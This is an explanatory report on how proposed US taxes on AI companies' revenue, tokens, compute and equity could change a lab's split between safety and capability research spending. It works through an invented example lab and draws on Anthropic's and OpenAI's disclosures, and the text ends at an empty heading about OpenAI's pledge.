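# How revenue and compute levies change an AI lab's split between safety and capabilities spending

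## What would be taxed, and what counts as safety spending?

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence models. They spend research money both on making models more capable and on making them less likely to cause serious harm. Governments and legislators are considering taxing these companies beyond the ordinary tax on corporate profits. Some proposals would tax a lab's sales, while others would tax the text its models produce for customers or the computing power those models run on. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from taxes on data-centre electricity to taxes on layoffs. The purposes of these taxes include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and checking the power of large companies.

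No study has yet measured how such a tax affects the way a lab divides its budget between safety and capabilities. The evidence comes from economic models, labs' disclosures about their spending, and other industries where a tax or a shortage of cash changed what firms spent on research and safety. The models' results depend on their assumptions, and applying findings from other industries to AI is an inference.

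### How a lab uses its money and its chips

Compute is computing power, which in practice means time on specialised chips in data centres. A lab needs it to run finished models that answer customers' requests (inference). It also needs compute for capability research, which aims to make models able to do more, and for safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.

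Most research compute goes to work other than the final training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and basic research.

All of these uses draw on the same stock of chips, so at any one time, more for one use means less for another. A chip being used to answer customers or test a new training method cannot also be used to probe an existing model for signs of deception. More chips would ease the conflict, but labs arrange their supply in very large blocks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

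Research also needs people, and the two inputs limit each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a simple formula, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, to express this:

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

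Under this formula, doubling compute while keeping staff constant multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Doubling both doubles the rate. The formula describes progress in AI software generally, and safety research may well have different exponents. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Safety's share of a lab's compute can therefore understate its share of the lab's staff. This applies to Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, which EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

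### The example lab

Real accounts are incomplete and change every quarter, so the calculations from here on use one invented company, the example lab. Its figures are round, cover one year, and are not taken from any real company.

| | Total | Of which compute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50bn | |
| Serving customers | $12bn | $12bn |
| Capability research | $25bn | $20bn |
| Safety research | $2bn | $1.2bn |
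| Other costs | $6bn | none |
| All costs | $45bn | $33.2bn |
| Surplus | $5bn | |

The safety share is safety research as a percentage of all research spending. The example lab's safety share is 7.4 percent measured in money ($2bn of $27bn) and 5.7 percent measured in compute ($1.2bn of $21.2bn). Because the two measures give different results, anyone citing a safety share has to specify which one they used.

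### What a government could tax

The base of a tax is what the rate applies to. For ordinary corporate income tax, the base is profit. A revenue levy takes a percentage of an AI company's sales, whether or not it makes a profit. A token tax applies to each unit of model output or use that the company sells; a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A compute levy taxes the computing power a lab buys, rents or uses, or the chips that supply it.

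The difference matters most for a company that makes no profit. Suppose the example lab's other costs are $11bn instead of $6bn in a bad year, so it spends exactly what it earns. Suppose it also sells 10 billion blocks of a million tokens each. The rates below are invented, except for the 21 percent US federal rate on corporate profits.

- Profit tax: 21% × $0 = $0.
- Revenue levy: 2% × $50bn = $1bn.
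- Token tax: $0.10 per block × 10 billion blocks = $1bn.
- Compute levy: 3% × $33.2bn = about $1bn.

In its normal year, the lab has a surplus of $5bn and would owe about $1.05bn in profit tax if the whole surplus were taxable. In the bad year it would owe no profit tax, but the other three bills would be unchanged.

The case is realistic, though less typical than it was. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. That now looks doubtful for Anthropic at least. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the document the company filed before selling shares to the public that it is profitable, because cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion and the reported loss of $80 billion came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose. Neither number is taxable profit, which depends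 on what a company may deduct. Even very profitable companies can owe little under the deduction rules. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 1.4 percent for Amazon and 7.9 percent for Alphabet.

A revenue levy and a token tax can raise the same sum but take different shares of a product's price. The example lab earns $5 per million tokens on average, so a tax of ten cents per million tokens would raise as much as a 2 percent revenue levy. The levy would take 2 percent of the price of every model, while the token tax would take 20 percent on a cheap model that sells at 50 cents per million tokens and 0.4 percent on an expensive one at $25.

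Compute levies need the most careful definition. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, describe a compute tax as a charge on the computing power that trains models, which would leave out the chips that serve customers. If "training" covered all research, the example lab's tax base would fall from $33.2bn to $21.2bn. If it covered only final training runs, most research compute would be exempt. Epoch AI estimates that about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than those runs. The compute a lab uses can also differ from the compute it owns, because some labs mainly rent from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. If the levy fell on chip owners, the cloud company would pay it and might pass it on to the lab as higher rent.

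### Safety work a lab must do, and safety work it could stop

Required safety spending pays for work that a lab must do to meet a law, a contract or a condition of sale. The rest is discretionary, meaning the lab could stop the work immediately without breaking a rule or losing a sale. A lab that needs to save money can cut discretionary spending far more easily, so any forecast of a levy's effect depends on which safety spending counts as discretionary.

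Since August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means that the models' reach or abilities could cause large-scale harm. These companies must evaluate their models, which includes deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses and documenting the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though the threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

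The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies its main requirements to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the company tests for catastrophic risks and guards its models against theft. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.05 percent of what the example lab spends on safety research in a year.

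The company largely decides what its framework promises on each topic. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026, Carnegie Endowment) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, a lab that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But a lab may rewrite its framework, and so end some of the spending that SB 53 makes compulsory, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) also notes that California neither sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release nor requires labs to undergo an audit.

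California may soon require safety work that labs now do by choice. A state report in November 2026 recommended that California set its own baseline standards and make independent testing compulsory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law. If the legislature adopts them, the work will become mandatory but will not otherwise change.

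Some safety work also falls in a grey area because it helps sell the product. Training a model to be reliable makes it less likely to delete a hospital's records and makes the hospital more likely to buy it. A misuse filter, which blocks requests for things like weapon designs, may both satisfy Article 55 and reassure a corporate customer's lawyers. Security measures protect a model from criminals who could misuse it and from competitors who could copy it. A lab short of money has commercial reasons to keep paying for all of this, but weaker ones to keep paying for research into whether a future model might deceive its developers, at least until a customer or regulator asks about it.

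### Prices, cash and who ends up paying

A household example shows the difference between a price effect and a cash effect. When the government raises the tax on petrol, driving becomes more expensive relative to taking the train, and some families take the train more. This change in the mix is a price effect. When a family's fixed insurance bill goes up by the same amount, driving and trains cost what they did before, but the family has less money for everything. This is a cash effect. What the family then gives up depends on what it can put off, and a holiday is easier to put off than rent.

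The price effect is the change in a lab's mix of work caused by a levy making one kind of work more expensive relative to another. A tax on chips, for instance, raises the cost of chip-heavy work more than the cost of staff-heavy work. The cash effect is the change in spending caused by the levy leaving the lab with less money. These definitions don't settle whether managers would keep funding discretionary safety research when money is short or cut it.

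Labs also differ in how easily they can pay a tax. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, and a company with that much could pay $1 billion without cutting anything. A lab that depends on each new funding round to keep operating might not be able to. The opposite extreme from a tax on chips is a tax on a true windfall, meaning a gain beyond what the company needed to make its investment worthwhile. Gordon and Patel note that such a tax leaves the underlying investment intact, but that windfalls are hard to capture in practice.

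Pass-through is the part of a levy that customers pay through higher prices. The more a lab can pass on, the less the levy reduces its cash. If the example lab owed $1bn and passed on 60 percent, its customers would pay $600m and the lab would pay $400m, before counting any customers who left because of the higher price. Many of those customers are businesses that use AI to make other things, so the cost of a token tax can spread further through the economy, as Gordon and Patel also point out.

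### A larger share can be a smaller sum

Suppose the example lab cuts capability research from $25bn to $20bn and safety research from $2bn to $1.8bn in a lean period. Its safety share rises from 7.4 to 8.3 percent, although it spends 10 percent less on safety research. If the lab instead booms and spends $35bn on capability research and $2.5bn on safety research, the share falls to 6.7 percent while safety spending rises by 25 percent.

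Whether the share or the amount of safety spending matters more depends on how one thinks the danger grows. If each advance in capability creates new problems for safety researchers, the share is the better guide, because it measures safety work relative to the work that creates the problems. If making models safe takes a roughly fixed amount of work, the amount spent matters more, along with the time available. A levy that slowed capability research and slightly reduced safety research would look good on the first view but poor on the second.

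### Three possible answers

A levy might reduce safety's share of spending. If the example lab owed $1bn, passed none of it on and wanted to keep its surplus, it would have to cut $1bn elsewhere. Taking $300m from safety research and $700m from capability research would lower the safety share to 6.5 percent. Safety research would lose 15 percent of its budget and capability research less than 3 percent. This outcome is likely if managers see discretionary safety work as the easiest thing to postpone.

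A levy might instead leave safety's share of research spending at 7.4 percent. The lab could charge customers more, accept a smaller surplus, or cut safety and capabilities research by the same 3.7 percent. The last option would still reduce safety spending by $74m.

Finally, lawmakers could design the levy to reward safety. The most obvious way is an offset, which lets a company subtract some or all of its qualifying safety spending from what it owes. If each extra dollar of safety research took 50 cents off the bill, the example lab could add $300m of research at a net cost of $150m. This assumes the $300m pays for new work. A lab could also claim the offset by relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated work as safety research without changing what its researchers do.

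## Which levies on AI firms have been proposed?

Members of the US Congress made most of the proposals still under consideration in the summer and autumn of 2026. None has become law. Ramzanali sorts his 34 options by who would pay. Ten would fall on data-centre operators, their investors and cloud providers, and another ten on AI companies and the businesses that use their products. Nearly every proposal below belongs to one of these two groups. The other fourteen cover chips, data, employers who automate jobs, and general reforms such as a wealth tax.

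### Taxes on tokens and sales

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the most precise of the bills, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, on August 6, 2026. Three other House Democrats have joined him. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large general-purpose model would owe the larger of two amounts each year. The first is a token tax of 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes. The second is a revenue levy of 3 percent of what customers pay it for AI services, plus certain dealings with affiliated companies. Both rates would rise once unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, passes 5 percent.

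If only the tokens it sells count, the example lab would owe $1.5bn (3% × $50bn), because the token calculation gives a smaller amount, $1bn (2% × $50bn). The $1.5bn is 30 percent of the lab's surplus in a normal year. Both rates apply to value, so the tax would not weigh more heavily on cheap models.

All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and charities to hire people in 17 fields, including child care and housing. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a separate rule because a company can use one without paying a lab. The company running the model would pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

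Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) lists three new taxes on the largest technology companies, without giving their rates. The taxes would apply to digital advertising revenue, AI use (measured by the data that models generate), and AI firms' "excess profits". The receipts would pay for training, small-business programmes and higher unemployment benefits, which would replace at least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks. The AI Horizon Fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time.

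Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill's tax on AI use puts a price on "computational processing" but defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Kilobytes measure file size, which is a poor guide to how much computing went into a file. Ten kilobytes holds three or four pages of plain English, which a model might write in seconds or after hours of work on a hard problem. If only the finished text counts, the tax would be the same in both cases. A one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units.

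Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has drafted a simpler revenue levy. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) cites a March Axios report that the tax would be progressive and non-deductible, meaning that a company could not subtract it when calculating taxable profit. In its normal year, the example lab would therefore bear the whole of a $1bn levy, whereas it could recover $210m of a deductible one through lower profit tax.

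Two state politicians have proposed taxing only business use of AI. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies a fraction of a cent per unit of data processed. He would exempt consumers and put the money in a sovereign wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, would put a token tax on commercial AI use and spend the revenue on apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

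Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the fullest academic case for token taxes, but they would tax the opposite customers. They propose a percentage surcharge on the tokens a provider bills. It would apply only to companies above a revenue threshold and only to final consumption, so a business that buys a chatbot to serve its own customers would pay nothing. They exempt business use because, in standard tax theory, taxing what firms use to make other things distorts how they produce. If consumers brought in 30 percent of the example lab's revenue (an invented figure), a 10 percent surcharge would raise 10% × $15bn = $1.5bn, as much as Casar's tax.

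Irwin and colleagues also want the tax to remove employers' incentive to replace workers with AI. The exemption works against this aim, because an employer that replaces its call centre with a chatbot is a business customer and would be exempt.

Tokens are also hard to count fairly. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, note that the same prompt can produce different token counts in different companies' models, and that the companies control the measure. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check a lab's reported counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use, a method borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods still have unsolved technical problems, and that companies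 running models on their own machines could escape the checks.

### Taxes on data centres

Supporters of a tax on computing power include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Simon Johnson, whom the Cato Institute (2026) quotes calling it a sensible lever for slowing automation. The detailed proposals in Congress instead target data centers.

Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use in a *Time* op-ed in May 2026, alongside a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations. She would spend the money on health care, jobs and education. A similar bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon would tax data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for public lands, affordable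 housing, waste clean-up and infrastructure. A data centre drawing one gigawatt continuously would owe about $88m a year.

In an August 2026 white paper, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed taxing the gross receipts of US data-centre operators and giving priority to workers displaced by AI. He would also end several tax breaks for data centres, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. According to the Tax Foundation, a July bill from Senator Mark Warner would restrict the same deduction for any data centre that devotes at least 20 percent of its use to developing or operating AI. Losing the deduction would raise the cost of compute for profitable owners, although it is not a levy, and would have little effect at first on owners with no taxable profit.

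### A tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a levy collected in shares instead of cash. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. "AI services" covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each company would issue enough new shares for the government to hold half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, which would halve the existing owners' stake.

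The tax would take no cash, but it would make cash harder to raise. Whenever the company later issued more shares, it would owe the government a matching number. A lab that wanted to sell 10 shares to investors would have to issue 20 and receive money for only 10. Shares given to staff would count as well. The effect would be worst for a lab that relies on repeated funding rounds to keep operating.

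The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates of about $7 trillion for the fund's starting value, so the first year's payment would be about $350 billion, or $1,000 per American. Under the bill, these payments cannot force the fund to sell its shares, so much of the cash would presumably have to come from dividends. An owner who needs dividends has a reason to prefer profit to research of any kind, including safety research.

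On the other hand, the public would gain votes through a seven-member commission. It would vote the government's shares, appoint directors and promote five goals, including public safety, even where these conflict with the company's financial interests. Sanders told reporters that this would let Americans stop AI developments that harm their lives, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. It could press a lab to do more safety research, but it could also use its influence to promote worker welfare, another of the five goals.

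### No AI levy in force yet

The federal bills are all at an early stage. Casar's is before two House committees. Sanders's went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, June 18, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Neither his bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor in late September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsor has to reintroduce it.

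No country appears to have a tax specifically on AI companies' revenue or on tokens, but general taxes do apply to AI. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, and lawyers are already working out when US state sales taxes apply to token purchases, as TaxProf Blog discusses. US tax law has mostly subsidised compute. Ramzanali lists sales-tax exemptions, property-tax reductions and fast write-offs for data centres, although a tariff on imported AI chips, which he counts as a chip tax, would make compute more expensive.

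Plans elsewhere are vaguer. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI but admitted he was unsure how. International talks are unlikely to settle this soon. The top US delegate to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wants AI kept out of its negotiations on digital taxes because the problem would be too hard to define, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026). A country that acts alone also risks retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that kept their taxes on digital services.

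### Do the proposals reach research, and do they spare safety?

A tax on sales affects a lab's research only by reducing the cash available for it, while a tax on electricity makes every experiment more expensive. The table shows which activities each proposal would tax, and whether its sponsors or published accounts of it mention special treatment for safety work.

| Proposal | Sales to customers | Research inside the lab | Special treatment for safety work |
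|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Yes | Only if the lab's own tokens count | None reported; some research uses exempt |
| Kelly | Yes | Only if the lab's own output counts | None reported |
| Schatz | Yes | No | None reported |
| Warren, Salinas | Through electricity | Through electricity | None reported |
| Wyden | Through data-centre receipts | If the lab rents its compute | None reported |
| Sanders | No | No | None in the tax; public safety is one goal of the fund |
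| Irwin and colleagues | Consumers only | No | None |

Casar's bill is harder to classify because his press release refers to the tokens that companies sell, while PRIA's summary refers to tokens processed. A lab processes many tokens that it never sells, for instance when its models write code, produce training data or are tested for dangerous abilities.

The wording could greatly affect the tax. The example lab uses $12bn of compute to serve customers who pay $50bn, so each dollar of compute spent running its models yields tokens with a market value of about $4.17. Suppose it also spent $6bn of its research compute running those models internally. If the tax counted these tokens at market value, they would add $25bn to the base, and the token calculation would come to 2% × $75bn = $1.5bn, the same as the revenue calculation. Beyond that point, every further $1bn of compute spent running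 models for safety or capability research would add about $83m of tax, compared with nothing under the press release's wording.

If the exclusion for some research uses covered commercial labs at all, it might exempt capability research as well as safety research. None of the proposals appears to contain an offset for safety spending or to reserve any revenue for safety research. Kelly's comes closest to funding such research, since his fund may pay for "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence", but the programmes he lists are all for workers and small businesses.

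### Raising money or slowing AI

Safety is missing from these proposals because their sponsors have other aims. One is to replace revenue from taxes on wages. The Congressional Budget Office expects the US government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026, against $404 billion in corporate taxes, so a large shift of income from workers to companies would reduce total tax revenue. Another is to support people who lose their jobs. Some advocates also want to slow automation. Slowing capability research so that safety research can catch up is not a stated aim of Casar's bill or Kelly's.

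The first purpose depends on a disputed forecast. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that opposes such taxes, calculates that tax revenue would decline only if labour's share of national income fell by five percentage points in a single year, which has never happened.

Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, see a conflict between raising money and slowing AI. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, while one that raises a lot of money can probably do little to slow AI down. Some invented numbers for the example lab show how far this holds:

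- A 2 percent levy cuts sales by 1 percent, to $49.5bn, and raises $990m.
- A 20 percent levy cuts sales by a fifth, to $40bn, and raises $8bn.
- A 60 percent levy cuts sales to $10bn and raises $6bn.

The middle case does some of both. The conflict is total only at very high rates, where a further increase would cut sales so much that the tax raised less money. But at Casar's 2 and 3 percent, Gordon and Patel are very likely right, and the tax itself is unlikely to slow capability research much.

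Some supporters want both effects anyway. Casar argues in a press release that his tax would raise money for jobs and save existing ones by helping to cancel the tax advantage of automating them. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, makes the same case for a 10 percent surcharge in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. He chose that rate because he estimates that employers pay about 10 percent in payroll taxes. Their argument is a reasonable reply to Gordon and Patel, since a tax could lead employers to choose workers over machines in some jobs without slowing AI as a whole.

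Equal rates still produce different bills. If an employer can pay a worker $60,000 or buy AI that does the same job for $40,000, adding 10 percent to each raises the costs to $66,000 and $44,000, so the employer still saves $22,000 by automating. The surcharge changes the decision only where AI is barely cheaper. Casar's sliding rates are a better answer because the tax would stay low unless unemployment rose. But they would make a lab's bill hard to predict, and the largest increases would come during recessions, when its customers might also be cutting back.

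### Would taxed compute move abroad?

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, argues that if America taxes AI, development will slow there or move elsewhere. Similarly, ITIF objects that a compute tax would redirect investment without slowing AI worldwide, and notes that companies are already looking at sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The Tax Foundation's analysts add that neither Wyden's nor Warner's proposal covers data centres outside the United States, which may encourage companies to build there.

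Whether a firm can avoid a levy by moving its servers depends on what is taxed. A data centre in Brazil would not pay Salinas's electricity tax. But Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax based on where the customer is, which would be due on sales to Americans wherever the servers were. The weak point of that design is customers who run open-weight models privately.

The evidence that a levy would make AI companies relocate is indirect. According to ITIF, companies now looking abroad are reacting to local and political opposition to data centres, and nobody has yet imposed a levy. Irwin and colleagues cite 2016 research by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva on how taxes affect where inventors live, but inventors can move more easily than data centres. Salinas's levy of $88m a year is small beside the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build a one-gigawatt site and fill it with chips,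 so it seems unlikely to decide a location by itself, though a much heavier compute levy might. A lab could then keep its researchers in San Francisco and run the same experiments on chips rented in the Gulf.

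## How much do labs spend on safety now?

To tell whether a levy had changed a lab's safety share, a researcher would need to know the share before the levy. Anthropic appears to be the only large lab that has published its share, and the figure covers a single week. Its accounts show more clearly how easily it could pay a levy. Outsiders know much less about OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

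### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published its figures on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to slow AI development together. The company tracks compute partly because outsiders could check the result, and calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

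The estimate that safety gets 6 percent of research compute comes from this exercise. It covers July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes, and excludes chips that were running models for customers.

A week is a short period for measuring a lab's safety share because a single training run can distort it. The example lab uses on average about $385m of compute a week for capability research and $23m for safety research, a safety share of 5.7 percent. If a big training run raised capability compute by half for one week, the share would fall to 3.8 percent, although the safety researchers would have as many chips as before.

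The result also depends on how Anthropic labelled the work. According to IT之家, the company called its estimate conservative because it left out work that makes models both more capable and safer, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse.

The first choice could change the safety share a great deal. If a tenth of the example lab's capability compute, or $2bn, went to work that also made its models safer, counting that work as safety research would raise the share from 5.7 to 15.1 percent. No levy now before Congress seems likely to change the share by nearly as much.

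Leaving out classifiers could also lower the safety figure substantially. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs publish regular reports on their compute, and includes an invented report in which classifiers use 4 percent of the total. At the example lab, 4 percent would be $1.33bn, more than the $1.2bn of compute that goes to safety research. But leaving classifiers out, as Anthropic does, is right for judging a levy, because screening for misuse helps to sell the product and is unlikely to be the first thing a lab cuts.

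News accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of all research compute. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind, in which case it would not measure safety spending.

Anthropic calls its metrics prototypes. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have. It also expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together. If such an agreement came in the same year as a levy, their effects would be very hard to separate.

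### One pool of chips

Anthropic made its accounts public on October 26, 2026, when it filed its S-1 with US regulators. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses that filing to model how a lab should divide its chips. He reports that at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers. The lower figure comes from the 2026 accounts, so at least 73 percent of compute spending in that period went to other uses, such as research or the company's own use of its models.

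If the whole 73 percent went to research and 6 percent of that was for safety, safety research used roughly 4.4 percent of all compute. The true figure is lower if much of the 73 percent was not research. The estimate also combines spending over several months with use in one week, so it could easily be wrong by a point or two.

Gan assumes that a lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. Safety then gets 9 percent of research compute, 1.5 times the share Anthropic measured. The example lab is closer to Anthropic's figures, with 36 percent of its compute going to customers and 5.7 percent of its research compute going to safety.

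Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool", meaning it can use the same chips for research, customers or its own staff. It also says that demand for compute has usually exceeded its supply. Chips moved from safety research to customers could therefore earn revenue. At the example lab's average of $4.17 in revenue per dollar of customer compute, moving $300m of compute this way could bring in as much as $1.25bn, if enough customers were waiting at current prices.

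Labs face this temptation even without a levy. A lab's accounts wouldn't show that it had moved the chips, because its spending on compute would stay the same. Only a record of how the chips were used would show the change.

In practice the pool is less flexible than the phrase suggests. Gan notes that Anthropic also warns investors that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that poorly suits its needs. For instance, chips set up for training may be poorly suited to answering customers' queries.

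### What Anthropic could pay

Anthropic's published results look contradictory because they measure different things. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter, alongside the $80bn loss and the $3.9bn of positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

The notes behind the loss are a form of debt that investors can exchange for shares. If a company sells $10bn of these notes and its shares then double in value, the notes become worth about $20bn to their holders, and the company records a $10bn loss without paying out any cash.

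Cash flow is the difference between the money a company receives and the money it pays out. If a customer pays in advance for a year of service, cash flow rises immediately, but the company recognises the revenue over the year. Adjusted operating margin is the profit from running the business as a percentage of revenue, after managers leave out costs they consider unrepresentative. Companies often leave out the cost of shares they give to staff.

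A lab would have to pay a revenue levy in cash, so cash flow and cash on hand are the best guides to whether it could afford one. The operating margin shows how large the levy would be relative to the lab's earnings. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn, and its adjusted profit was 11 percent of that, or about $1.85bn. A levy at Casar's 3 percent would have cost $504m, or 27 percent of the adjusted profit, close to the example lab's 30 percent.

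Anthropic could easily pay the levy, at least for now. A full year at the third-quarter rate would cost about $2bn, and the company has $131bn in cash. Mowshowitz also reports that revenue grew by 45 percent over the quarter. That is an increase of about $5.2bn, ten times what the levy would have taken.

Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800bn, about six times its cash. Most are multi-year agreements made well before the chips are running. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and he adds that a fall in demand could put heavy pressure on margins.

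Some of these agreements can be ended at short notice. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic for $1.25bn a month through May 2029, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). That is $15bn a year, more than seven times the levy. But either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about three months of payments, or $3.75bn.

A 3 percent levy alone would therefore give Anthropic little financial reason to cut safety research today. The danger would come if customers left while compute bills stayed the same. A revenue levy would then shrink along with sales, but it would still take cash from a company short of it.

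Anthropic's safety spending depends on who runs the company as well as what it can afford. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, in this case developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake chooses a majority of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors would therefore find it hard to force a cut in safety research.

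The founders could still decide to make one. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to help build better AI. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. If he is right and cash ran short, the company would have a strong commercial reason to protect capability research and no independent board devoted to protecting safety research.

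### The other labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published no figure comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent. They also do not disclose what share of their research money or staff time goes to safety.

According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. They show $34bn of costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The operating loss was about a third of the $60.4bn net loss, which includes items outside the running of the business.

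| | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI, whole of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.8bn | $13.07bn |
| Operating result | $1.85bn profit (adjusted) | $20.92bn loss |
| Cost of a 3 percent levy | $504m | $392m |
| Levy compared with operating result | 27 percent of the profit | 1.9 percent of the loss |

The table does not compare the two companies' present financial health, because the periods differ and OpenAI has grown since. It shows that a revenue levy can be small relative to the losses of a lab that already depends on investors. A lab that has persuaded investors to cover $20.92bn in losses can probably persuade them to cover another $392m for the levy. If they refused, OpenAI could not pay the levy out of operating profit, because it had none.

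Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that make large profits from advertising and report research spending as a single total for the whole business, so an outsider cannot find the safety budget in it. xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes, SpaceX uses its data centres for its own models, including Grok 5, and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic. Even a complete count of SpaceX's chips would therefore not show how many xAI's researchers use.

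### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

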